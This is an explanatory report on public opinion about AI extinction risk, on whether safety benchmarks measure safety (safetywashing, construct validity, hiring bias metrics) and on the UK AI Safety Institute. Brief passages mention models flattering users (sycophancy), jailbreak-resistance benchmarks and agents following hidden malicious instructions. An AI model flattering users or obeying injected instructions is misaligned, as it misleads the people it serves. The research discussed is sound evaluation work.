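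The public may never have been as distracted as the critics feared. According to the Inquirer, research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who promote AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. The group would have preferred to find that a decade of spending had made people afraid of extinction.

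## Does talk of catastrophe make the public care less about present harm?

The Seismic Foundation's ranking shows what people worry about, but not whether they would worry more about biased software or lost jobs if nobody had warned them of extinction. To find that out, researchers have to warn some people and not others, then ask both groups about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, did this three times in 2024, with 10,800 people in all. They found no consistent sign that the warnings distracted people from present harms (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025).

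### The Zurich experiments

Hoes and Gilardi used Prolific, an online survey panel, to recruit 3,000 Americans on 1 February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on 21 May, and 4,800 Americans on 13 June. They balanced each sample by ideology and gender and let nobody take part twice.

Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones, rewritten by ChatGPT in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in tone or politics.

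Participants then rated several possible outcomes of AI, including catastrophes and present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In February they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

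They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, including the distraction hypothesis. By convention, a result counts as significant if its p-value is below 0.05. With so many tests, some results will meet that threshold by chance, so they also calculated stricter, adjusted p-values.

| What people rated | Month and scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
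| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines clearly had some effect, since people who read about extinction became more inclined to think AI could cause it. Distraction would have lowered their ratings of immediate harm, but six of the seven estimates for immediate harm are positive. Only February's remains statistically significant after the adjustment.

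The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which only just misses statistical significance. Critics would predict such a fall, because a biased hiring program may seem less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. The larger June experiment did not reproduce it. June's unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with a small fall but not with one as large as May's. However, the June sample was entirely American, so the experiment could not have detected the fall if it came mainly from the British half of the May sample. No other team appears to have published a replication in either country.

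In June, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, even after reading about extinction. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd because existential harms could include human extinction. Perhaps some people did not take the more drastic statements literally.

In the University of Zurich's announcement, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* went further, saying that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

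The experiments don't support such a strong conclusion. Participants read five headlines once and answered questions in the same survey, whereas the critics were complaining about months of coverage. If the open letters of 2023 had already dulled people's concern about bias, they would have done so in all four groups, including the control group, and comparing the groups would not reveal it. The estimates also compare people who read about extinction with people who read no headlines, so they don't show what happens when an editor runs a story about extinction instead of one about bias.

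A much smaller survey supports the same conclusion. For a four-week project on a course in AI governance, Friedrich surveyed 82 students and found more support for tackling ethics problems among those who had first been prompted to think about safety. This is weak evidence because the sample was small and included only students.

### Making people choose

A participant who rates harms can give every one the top score. The distraction argument is about scarce attention, so it also matters what people do when they have to choose between harms.

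*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The team, who work in advocacy and communications, two of them at the Seismic Foundation, wanted to know which warnings would get people to sign a petition or contact a representative. They tested three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each question showed four messages at random, and participants picked the most and least compelling. Everyone answered 15 questions, so they saw each message about three times. A message that people picked as most and least compelling equally often scored around zero.

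Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. Scores varied least among the messages about children, so their exact wording seems to have mattered little. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest participants. People more often chose messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk had the lowest score. It came last or second to last in most demographic groups and did best among 18- to 24-year-olds, who ranked it fourth out of six.

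Trippenbach and colleagues did not measure whether a message about extinction changed anyone's view of jobs, so their study did not test distraction. But it does weaken one of the argument's premises. Critics feared that extinction was such a gripping story that duller, more urgent ones could not compete with it, but it was the least gripping of the stories tested.

The result isn't very encouraging for AI ethics either. Inequality, the theme closest to that field's concerns, also did badly, and the test had no separate theme for bias or privacy. The public evidently doesn't divide AI's dangers the way the two research communities do.

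The ranking also depends heavily on individual messages, because each theme had only three. One message read "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." People disliked it so much that it lowered the mental-health theme's average, which would otherwise have been zero. Better sentences about extinction might also have scored higher. Even the highest-scoring message may not lead to any political action. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility.

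Trippenbach and colleagues also examined Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but stayed very low overall. The British government's summit on AI safety that November barely affected them. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when they rose along with a much larger surge of searches about AI and suicide. Newspapers were then covering the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search data are volatile, but Raine's death seems to have increased public interest in regulation more than any warning about human extinction did.

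### The polls of 2026

Warnings about extinction became much more common after these experiments, particularly in September 2026. If these warnings were crowding out other worries, concern about present harms should have weakened as fear of extinction grew.

Fear that AI will end humanity has grown among American liberals but barely changed among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent by 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. At the end of September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put concern about a possible threat to human survival at 73 per cent, but Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans were "much more worried" about people using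 AI to harm others.

Concern about jobs has not weakened. In a Pew Research Center survey from June, 71 per cent of Americans expected AI to mean fewer jobs, and 52 per cent felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021 (TechSpot, *Pew survey*, 2026). *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), also from Pew, describes a continuing rise in concern among the young, and Gallup (2026) found that worry about job losses had increased. Americans were still concerned about their jobs in a CBS News poll in mid-September, when the heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

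So the two kinds of worry have risen together. One may have encouraged the other, or people may have been reacting to AI itself, which became far more capable and more widely used over the same years. That reaction could hide a small distraction effect. Job losses are also a poor stand-in for discrimination, the harm that ethics researchers have studied most. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* covers a wider range of harms, though its questions were about technology in general. In that survey, 41 per cent of Americans were concerned that a technology would end the human race, while 84 per cent were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83 per cent about its effect on privacy.

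People can worry about an AI catastrophe without making AI a political priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from around the start of June. It found that 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent of all voters put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high, which leaves about 2 per cent who did both. Most of the 6 per cent must therefore have had some other reason for ranking AI so high. Fear of extinction can hardly be taking much political attention away from present harms if most people who feel it do not treat AI as a priority.

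### What newspapers and legislatures paid attention to

The critics were at least as worried about editors, ministers and foundations as about ordinary readers, and a survey of the public cannot detect a change in a minister's agenda. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, says that Hoes and Gilardi's findings count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. Counting what newspapers and legislatures produced would give better evidence, but *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that there are still relatively few large-scale studies of how people discuss AI.

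In the longest recent count, *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) searched 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 for any that contained at least one term from a list about AI and one from a list about risk. Such articles rose from 0.31 per cent of the newspaper's articles in 2016 to 7.70 per cent in 2025, with a particularly sharp rise after 2022. Because the subject's share of the newspaper grew about 25-fold, stories about extinction did not have to take space from stories about other AI risks.

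Shen then used software to find recurring topics in the articles and matched them to the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI's dangers. The topics matched four domains, which were privacy and security, misinformation, misuse, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. None matched discrimination or the domain that includes loss of control. But the matching was loose. The biggest peaks in "misinformation" were mostly news about AI laws and companies' voluntary commitments.

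*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is a broader count of how often news outlets mention each kind of harm. It covers English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, found harms in 16,312 articles, then summarised and classified them. Half the articles mentioned societal risks, chiefly economic disruption and deception. About a third mentioned legal risks and risks to people's rights, and 13.0 per cent mentioned discrimination and bias. Existential risk appeared in 7.2 per cent and environmental harm in 1.9 per cent. The model put about 15 per cent of a hand-checked sample into plainly wrong categories, but correcting such errors would probably not make existential risk the dominant topic.

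*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, applied the MIT categories to 12,385 articles from six countries. In the United States, discrimination and toxic content appeared in 20.2 per cent of articles, and AI safety, failures and limitations in 20.0 per cent. The second category includes ordinary unreliability as well as loss of control, so the similar figures don't show that loss of control got as much coverage as discrimination and toxic content. Left-leaning outlets tended to write about weak guardrails and right-leaning ones about catastrophe. Both counts also pool nearly three years of coverage, so they can't show whether bias got a smaller share of it after the open letters of 2023.

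The best count for legislatures covers American states, and it shows that their AI committees neglected catastrophe more than present harm. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) coded the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one, and compared them with research papers in the MIT repository. Discrimination appeared in 61 per cent of the reports. None discussed AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, a risk that 48 per cent of the papers mention. Only about three reports mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. National governments and the EU may have behaved quite differently.

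The committees also neglected some of the larger questions that ethics researchers ask. Only about three reports dealt with the concentration of power, three with environmental damage and one with the loss of human agency. The reports barely mention extinction, so talk of it is unlikely to explain these gaps. Migineishvili and colleagues point instead to the people the committees consulted. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside contributors came from industry and three from civic groups.

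## Has safety been reduced to tests and metrics?

Even if talk of extinction takes nothing away from work on present harm, safety could still displace that work in a less visible way. Many officials have turned to tests to judge whether AI is safe. The tick-box criticism is that safety has come to mean passing measurable tests, so questions that no test captures are left out. A minister might then think the government had dealt with AI's effects on society when it had only collected test scores.

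### How a worry becomes a score

Suppose a developer worries that its new model could help an amateur make a pathogen. It names this as a threat, chooses something measurable to stand in for it, and decides what score would be alarming. It then runs the test and either releases the model or adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse questions about dangerous viruses. A benchmark is a reusable test of this kind, with a fixed set of questions and a rule for scoring the answers. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, using a definition of safety broad enough to include bias. Its counts show how much can be lost between naming a threat and acting on a test result.

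Tests built around named threats can miss the ones nobody has thought of. In the review, 170 of the benchmarks, or 81 per cent, tested for known risks with prompts written in advance, and only two looked for behaviour that nobody had foreseen. The people who name the threats also decide which ones matter. Most developers' safety frameworks leave out racial discrimination, and a developer can follow such a framework fully without ever testing for bias.

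More is lost when a test uses a proxy, or measurable stand-in. No developer can ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so it might give the model a multiple-choice virology exam. One such exam is called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. A model could do well in the exam and still be unable to help an amateur whose cell cultures keep dying. Another common proxy is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model turns down. But 68 per cent of the benchmarks used single exchanges, whereas a determined user may spend an hour rephrasing the request.

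Setting a threshold requires a judgement about how bad each failure would be. In the review, 79 per cent of benchmarks counted passes and failures, which avoids that judgement. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished harms by severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the distinction.

A score can also mislead because it leaves out how often people make the request in real life. Yu and colleagues suggest a correction:

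estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, refused 97.8 per cent of test requests about self-harm and 84.8 per cent of those for sexual content. In a large collection of real conversations with chatbots, 0.05 per cent of requests concerned self-harm and 5.93 per cent were sexual. By the formula, the model would wrongly answer a self-harm request about once in 90,000 queries and a sexual one about once in 110. (The paper prints a lower frequency for sexual content, but that figure does not follow from its own inputs.) The second failure would be about 800 times as common as the first, even though the two refusal rates are fairly similar. Severity also matters, because the rarer failure may do more damage.

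After testing a model, the developer usually considers either releasing it or adding safeguards first. It seldom considers abandoning the product or asking the people it will affect. The test score then reaches readers who know nothing about the choices behind it. For example, HELM Safety averages a model's results on five benchmarks, and *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) notes that people commonly read this one number as a measurement of how safe the model is.

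### A hiring model that passes every danger test

A hypothetical company sells a language model for screening job applications. Its engineers have tested the model for help with weapons, skill at cyberattacks and attempts to escape human control, and it has passed every test. An employer then uses it to screen 1,000 applicants from each of two ethnic groups. The model selects 30 per cent of the first group and 18 per cent of the second.

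Under the four-fifths rule, a rough guideline in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), American regulators generally treat a selection rate below 80 per cent of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Adverse impact means that a hiring procedure works against a group, whether or not anyone intended it. Here the ratio is 0.18 ÷ 0.30 = 0.6, well below 0.8. The danger tests could not have revealed this because they had nothing to do with hiring.

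Adding one more test would not necessarily solve the company's problem, because the ratio is also a metric, and the vendor can improve it without improving much else. Selecting 60 more people from the second group would raise the ratio to 0.8. Rejecting 75 more people from the first group would do the same but help nobody. A lottery would have an expected ratio of 1, but it would take no account of whether anyone could do the job.

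Under American law, the ratio is only part of the test. Once a plaintiff has shown that a procedure causes a disparate impact, the employer must prove that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, as National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, says the underlying question is whether the screening device measures what the job requires. Burrows used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law on job discrimination. In May 2023 the agency issued guidance, EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023), on how existing law applied to selection tools that use AI.

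Neither the danger tests nor the ratio would establish whether the employer should use such a system at all, or whether a rejected applicant can find out why and appeal to a person. Burrows warns that these tools can turn down qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. Such an applicant may want an explanation more than a better average for the group.

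### What the critics think is missing

In *AI Safety*, Deepak P. (2024) argues from a similar case. An AI system rejects a woman's job application for reasons that correlate with her sex or race, though nobody told it to consider either. Software testers and security staff would find no bug or intrusion. She would have to complain herself, usually with proof. But the system doesn't explain its decisions, so she may never learn that she has grounds to complain. If "safe" means free of visible harm, the employer can keep calling the system safe.

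Deepak P., a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast, wants openness about the code and training data, the objectives that the makers built in, and the reasons for each decision. In October 2023, an American executive order on AI required developers to share their safety results with the government, but not with the public.

The harm can also fall on people other than the customer. In Policy Circle's *AI safety*, Deepak P. imagines a ride-hailing app that picks the driver with the best ratings. The passenger gets a safe, efficient ride. One driver loses the work because of low ratings that were not his fault, and the driver who gets it gives much of the fare to the company. Deepak P. fears that a "safe AI" label would make such a business look respectable.

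Deepak P. classifies the biased rejection as misalignment, a central subject of safety research, so this part of the argument seems aimed less at the field than at the short list of problems that governments had adopted from it. The article has weaker support for its claim that enthusiasm for safety had already pushed the EU's AI Act away from protecting people. As evidence, it compares the wording of the 2021 draft law with a December 2023 press release, which also promised respect for fundamental rights.

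Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger, two Edinburgh professors, were more concerned with who designs the tests. They wrote the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety* shortly before the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023. The government's Frontier AI Taskforce had just announced it was hiring technical experts "at start-up speed". Vallor and Luger agreed that the state needed them but thought it would need others too. Car engineers had designed seatbelts and crash-test dummies around the average man, and women died in crashes at much higher rates. The makers of pulse oximeters, which clip to a finger and estimate oxygen in the blood, had not made sure the devices worked on darker skin. During the Covid pandemic, the oximeters routinely missed dangerously low oxygen levels in darker-skinned patients.

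Those engineers did test their products, but on the wrong bodies, and none of them was likely to notice. Better tests, such as ones that use a dummy shaped like a woman, can fix this. But Vallor and Luger also raised questions that no such test could settle. They asked for whom the risk is low when officials call an existing system "low risk", and whether the public would give up some justice or civil liberty in return for more safety.

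In July 2023 Alondra Nelson and the philosopher Seth Lazar had made a related case in a *Science* editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023). They noted that large companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from their current products. They called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and argued that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers. They still wanted a field called AI safety, but with a broader scope. That November Lazar helped to organise a meeting of safety and ethics researchers, described in Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). Afterwards, according to the Stanford McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, he called for combining deep technical work with an equally good understanding of incentives and power.

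This demand is less radical than it may seem to a machine-learning researcher. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* points out that safety engineers have long used sociotechnical methods. Plane crash investigators, for example, examine the crew's working hours and the airline's maintenance budget as well as the wing. A safety test that covers only the model is narrow by the standards of safety engineering.

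Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, makes the most political version of the complaint. Chen, the policy director of Data & Society, was responding to a speech in which Vice President Kamala Harris had defined AI safety broadly enough to cover threats to both humanity and individuals. Chen thought this was clever politics, since both camps could support it, but expected it to narrow the range of remedies. Governments would set standards and ask for reports, but leave alone the constant surveillance and the weakening of workers that, in Chen's view, make AI profitable.

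Chen models this argument on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of American policing. The Truman administration promised to protect Black Americans from "lawless violence" by white mobs. In Murakawa's account, this implied that lawful violence was acceptable, so reformers worked on police procedure, and the result was a more modern police force and far more prisoners. Chen fears that campaigners against harmful AI will likewise be able to demand only another audit.

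The parallel shows how a call for safety could backfire, but Chen names no AI policy in which an audit replaced something stronger, and the article appeared too early to have many possible examples. Still, better testing would not answer this criticism. Vallor and Luger's engineers could have tested on more kinds of people, but the hiring company in Chen's case could pass a perfectly accurate audit and still record every keystroke of the people it hired.

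### The safetywashing study

One of the most detailed criticisms of safety tests, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), came from inside the safety community. Many of the researchers behind it worked at the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that published the 2023 statement on extinction. They suspected that many safety benchmarks mostly measured how capable a model was. If so, a company could train a larger model and announce its higher "safety" scores as progress on safety, without having done anything to make the model safer. They called this safetywashing.

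To check, they first needed a single number for general capability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put them in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescaled every column to have the same average and spread. Then they found the weighting of the tests along which the models differed most, which statisticians call the first principal component, or PC₁. Each model's capability score was its weighted total:

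capability scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This one number accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the table. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so a safety benchmark with a similar figure was hardly distinct from a capability test. The researchers counted anything below 0.40 as low.

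| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on oversight) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Answering questions about people when the passage contains the answer | 0.77 |
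| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Not guessing from stereotypes when the passage leaves the answer open | −0.37 |
| TAP | Resisting prompts designed to get round refusals | −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

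Around half of the benchmarks were closely tied to capability. Models that knew more about ethics did not necessarily behave better, since the more capable ones did well on ETHICS but were more inclined to flatter the user. The more capable models also knew more that would help someone make a weapon. Most of the bias benchmarks had low correlations with capability, as a safety benchmark should, but companies did not always use the right ones. Google DeepMind had reported results on the disambiguated half of BBQ as a safety metric, although BBQ included that half only as a comparison.

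Ren and colleagues attribute safetywashing to researchers who assume that anything a safety team publishes is safety research, companies that want to look responsible, and grant applicants who describe their work in whatever terms will please the funder. They recommend that designers report each new safety benchmark's correlation with capability and look for benchmarks where it is low. They are critical of work that relies on verbal argument, and call alignment theory "counterproductive" as a guide for machine-learning research. Their study supports the tick-box critics' suspicion of scores, but they draw nearly the opposite lesson, that the field needs more measurement and less philosophy.

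A benchmark with a high correlation can still measure safety. If skilled drivers have fewer crashes, a count of crashes still measures safe driving, but a driving school can't take credit for a low count among pupils who were already skilled. Ren and colleagues make a similar point when they advise safety researchers not to work on problems that larger models will solve anyway. The figure of "around half" also depends on which benchmarks they included. One was Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the better of two answers, and many people would call that a test of usefulness.

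### Whether the tests measure what their names suggest

Later researchers have asked the more basic question of whether a benchmark measures what it is named after. Psychologists call this construct validity, and Burrows asks a similar question about hiring tools. A test of "honesty" has construct validity if its scores reflect honesty and not, say, vocabulary.

AI benchmarks of all kinds have a poor record. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a 2025 review by Bean and colleagues examined 445 articles that introduced benchmarks and found that only 16 per cent used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. Another 2025 review, for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, listed nine systemic problems, including bad incentives and the risk that developers will game the tests.

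In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested safety benchmarks on a much larger scale than Ren and colleagues had. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and dropped eight benchmarks that gave unusable rankings. They reasoned that if two benchmarks both measure bias, a model that does well on one should usually do well on the other. Capability benchmarks passed this check, but safety benchmarks often failed it. For bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content, the correlations were frequently close to zero or negative. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024, so old models did not cause the low correlations.

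The tests closest to the concerns of AI ethics did no better than the rest. BBQ gives a model a short passage, for example one saying that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A sexist model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly. Across the 53 models, accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Yet BBQ is often the only bias test whose results companies publish when they release a model. A fairness test called DecodingTrust asks the model to guess whether someone earns more than $50,000 from details that include race and sex. A model that knows more about real inequality may give more unequal guesses and so score worse.

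The form of the question also affected the rankings. One benchmark's scores for racial bias and gender bias correlated more closely than two different benchmarks' scores for gender bias. Whether a benchmark used one language model to grade another's written answers was a better predictor of which benchmarks agreed than their subject was. A buyer who compares two products on "gender bias" may therefore mostly be comparing how they handle a particular test format.

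Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement doesn't prove the tests are badly made. Safety may have many aspects that don't necessarily rise and fall together, like the five signs that doctors add up to score a newborn's health. But that would make a single safety score harder to justify. They also acknowledge that opponents of safety testing could misuse their findings, and say they want to improve the tests.

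Agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, raise the same problem. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared benchmarks for agents using models released in 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, contains 571 records of what agents did, and the model has to say whether each record is unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines two proportions: how many of the unsafe records the model catches, and how many of its "unsafe" verdicts are right. Suppose a program answers "unsafe" every time without reading anything. It catches all the unsafe records, and since a proportion π of the records really are unsafe, that proportion of its verdicts is right. Its score is then

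F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

With π at 0.527, the program scores 0.69. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, although all five distinguished safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. Like the hiring lottery, the program scores well by ignoring what the test is meant to measure.

The same 18 models also ranked differently on the three benchmarks that most models completed. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. It came last at recognising harmless records in R-Judge and second to last at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it was given. AgentHarm's score does not separate refusing a task from failing at it, so a model that is too weak to complete a harmful task can look as safe as one that refuses. Wang and colleagues stress that these benchmarks test different behaviour and that disagreement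 does not make any of them invalid. But a developer can't treat the result of any one benchmark as a measure of overall safety.

Researchers can make a test reflect people's lives more closely. To illustrate their recommendations, Yu and colleagues built a benchmark of conversations with American teenagers about mental health, including some in which the teenager hints at a problem or reveals it gradually. They combined the results with estimates of how many teenagers use each chatbot and how common and serious each problem is. In scenarios about suicide attempts, a model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic each responded inadequately 12.5 per cent of the time, but the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for OpenAI's because far more teenagers use it. The estimate rests on rough assumptions, and the language model that graded the conversations agreed exactly with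 an expert on only 77 per cent of a small sample. The estimate does account for the number of people exposed, which a failure rate leaves out, but it doesn't settle whether a teenager in crisis should be talking to a chatbot.

### Checklists and fairness metrics

Critics called AI ethics a tick-box exercise well before AI safety faced the same criticism. In the late 2010s, companies and governments published dozens of sets of ethical principles for AI, and critics dismissed many of them as "ethics washing". Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that principles alone could not guarantee ethical AI. Doctors also work from broad principles, but they have a duty to their patients and can lose their licence for breaking it, whereas AI developers had nothing comparable.

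Checklists were meant to help teams put the principles into practice. Like a pilot's checklist, they can remind a team of steps it already intends to take. But an engineer can truthfully tick "Have you considered the effect on vulnerable groups?" after a minute's thought. Teams also get the checklist after someone else has decided to build the product, so "Should we be doing this?" is seldom on it, or comes too late to matter.

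Fairness metrics were more rigorous but had a similar problem. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) describe how computer scientists took the four-fifths rule, one part of American discrimination law, and turned it into a general "disparate impact" metric, which programmers then built into popular fairness software. A user might see a ratio of 0.81 and conclude that the system was fair, but a court would treat the ratio as one piece of evidence and might also ask whether the system was relevant to the job. Watkins and colleagues describe this as a wake-up call for computer scientists, particularly those in AI ethics.

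Yu and colleagues think safety benchmarks could repeat the history of fairness frameworks. In their view, those frameworks succeeded because they suited scholars, businesses, campaigners and journalists, but they confined the discussion to technical terms and missed basic questions of justice. This account suggests that the tick-box problem arises because institutions want something they can compare and publish, whether the subject is bias or bioweapons. AI safety is not excused by sharing this fault with AI ethics, but moving money from safety to ethics would probably not fix the problem by itself.

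### What regulators can do with a number

Metrics can also reveal some harms that individual cases don't show, a use that critics tend to overlook. The woman in Deepak P.'s example can't tell why the system rejected her, and an explanation of her case might not help, because one can find a plausible reason for turning down almost anyone. The pattern appears only when someone counts how many applicants from each group the system selects. The ratio of 0.6 can't give her an appeal, but it may be her best evidence that something is wrong.

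American regulators have relied on such numbers. Each year, private employers with at least 100 staff must report their employees' race, ethnicity and sex by job type on a form called the EEO-1. The EEOC has used these reports to find disparities within particular companies and to guide its investigations, according to Morgan Lewis' *EEOC Proposes Rescinding Employer Data Reporting Requirements* (2026). An agency could hardly do this if it had only a general duty of fairness to enforce, because it would not know which of many thousands of employers to investigate first.

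The EEOC voted to scrap the form on 21 July 2026. The agency put the form's burden on employers at 5.2 million hours of work and about $273 million a year. *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied* (Morrissette, 2026) defends the form for the reason given in its title. Civil rights campaigners also asked to keep it, though they have as much reason as anyone to resent box-ticking.

The four-fifths rule may also be dropped. In July the EEOC announced plans to withdraw the guidelines that contain it, with a target date of November. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency later sent the plan to the White House for review. The law against disparate impact would remain in force, and applicants could still sue. The National Law Review explains that employers would lose an officially approved method for showing that a selection procedure is related to the job,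 but would be just as liable if they could not show it.

A metric has an effect only if an official is willing to act on it, and a new administration can remove both. This applies to a danger threshold for bioweapons as much as to a hiring ratio. Some states and cities, by contrast, are requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools. Employers there will probably keep comparing selection rates whatever the federal government decides, but whether a rejected applicant gets an explanation or an appeal will depend on what else those laws require.

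## What were the safety institutes set up to study, and what do they study?

In early 2023 hardly anyone outside the AI companies was testing the most advanced models for danger. That April the British government set up a taskforce to do so, with an initial budget of £100 million, and in November it turned the taskforce into the first AI safety institute. Ministers promised that the institute, AISI, would study bias and misinformation as well as weapons and loss of control over AI. AISI has since done substantial research on some of AI's social effects, particularly persuasion and emotional dependence, but it has published very little on discrimination, working conditions or environmental impact.

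### From a taskforce to an international network

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) argued that governments should not rely on companies "marking their own homework", and that only states could properly assess threats to national security. He did not want to rush to legislate, because he doubted that anyone could write sensible laws about something they did not fully understand, so the government would first learn to test models. The institute would examine new types of AI, "exploring all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme.

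The following week Sunak hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The government launched AISI there and, in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, repeated the promise to cover social harms. The United States announced its own institute that week, as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Japan followed in February 2024. At a second summit, in Seoul that May, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form an international network of institutes, whose members first met in San Francisco in November.

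Most of these bodies test models, do safety research and pass information between governments, companies and academics, according to Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*. Few can order a company to do anything. The main exception is the EU's AI Office, which helps enforce the AI Act. It can demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose models and fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

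AISI has no such powers. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that the institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system "safe" and would take no responsibility for release decisions. It also said that companies would share information voluntarily. Politico reported in April 2024 that many companies had still not let governments test their most advanced models before release.

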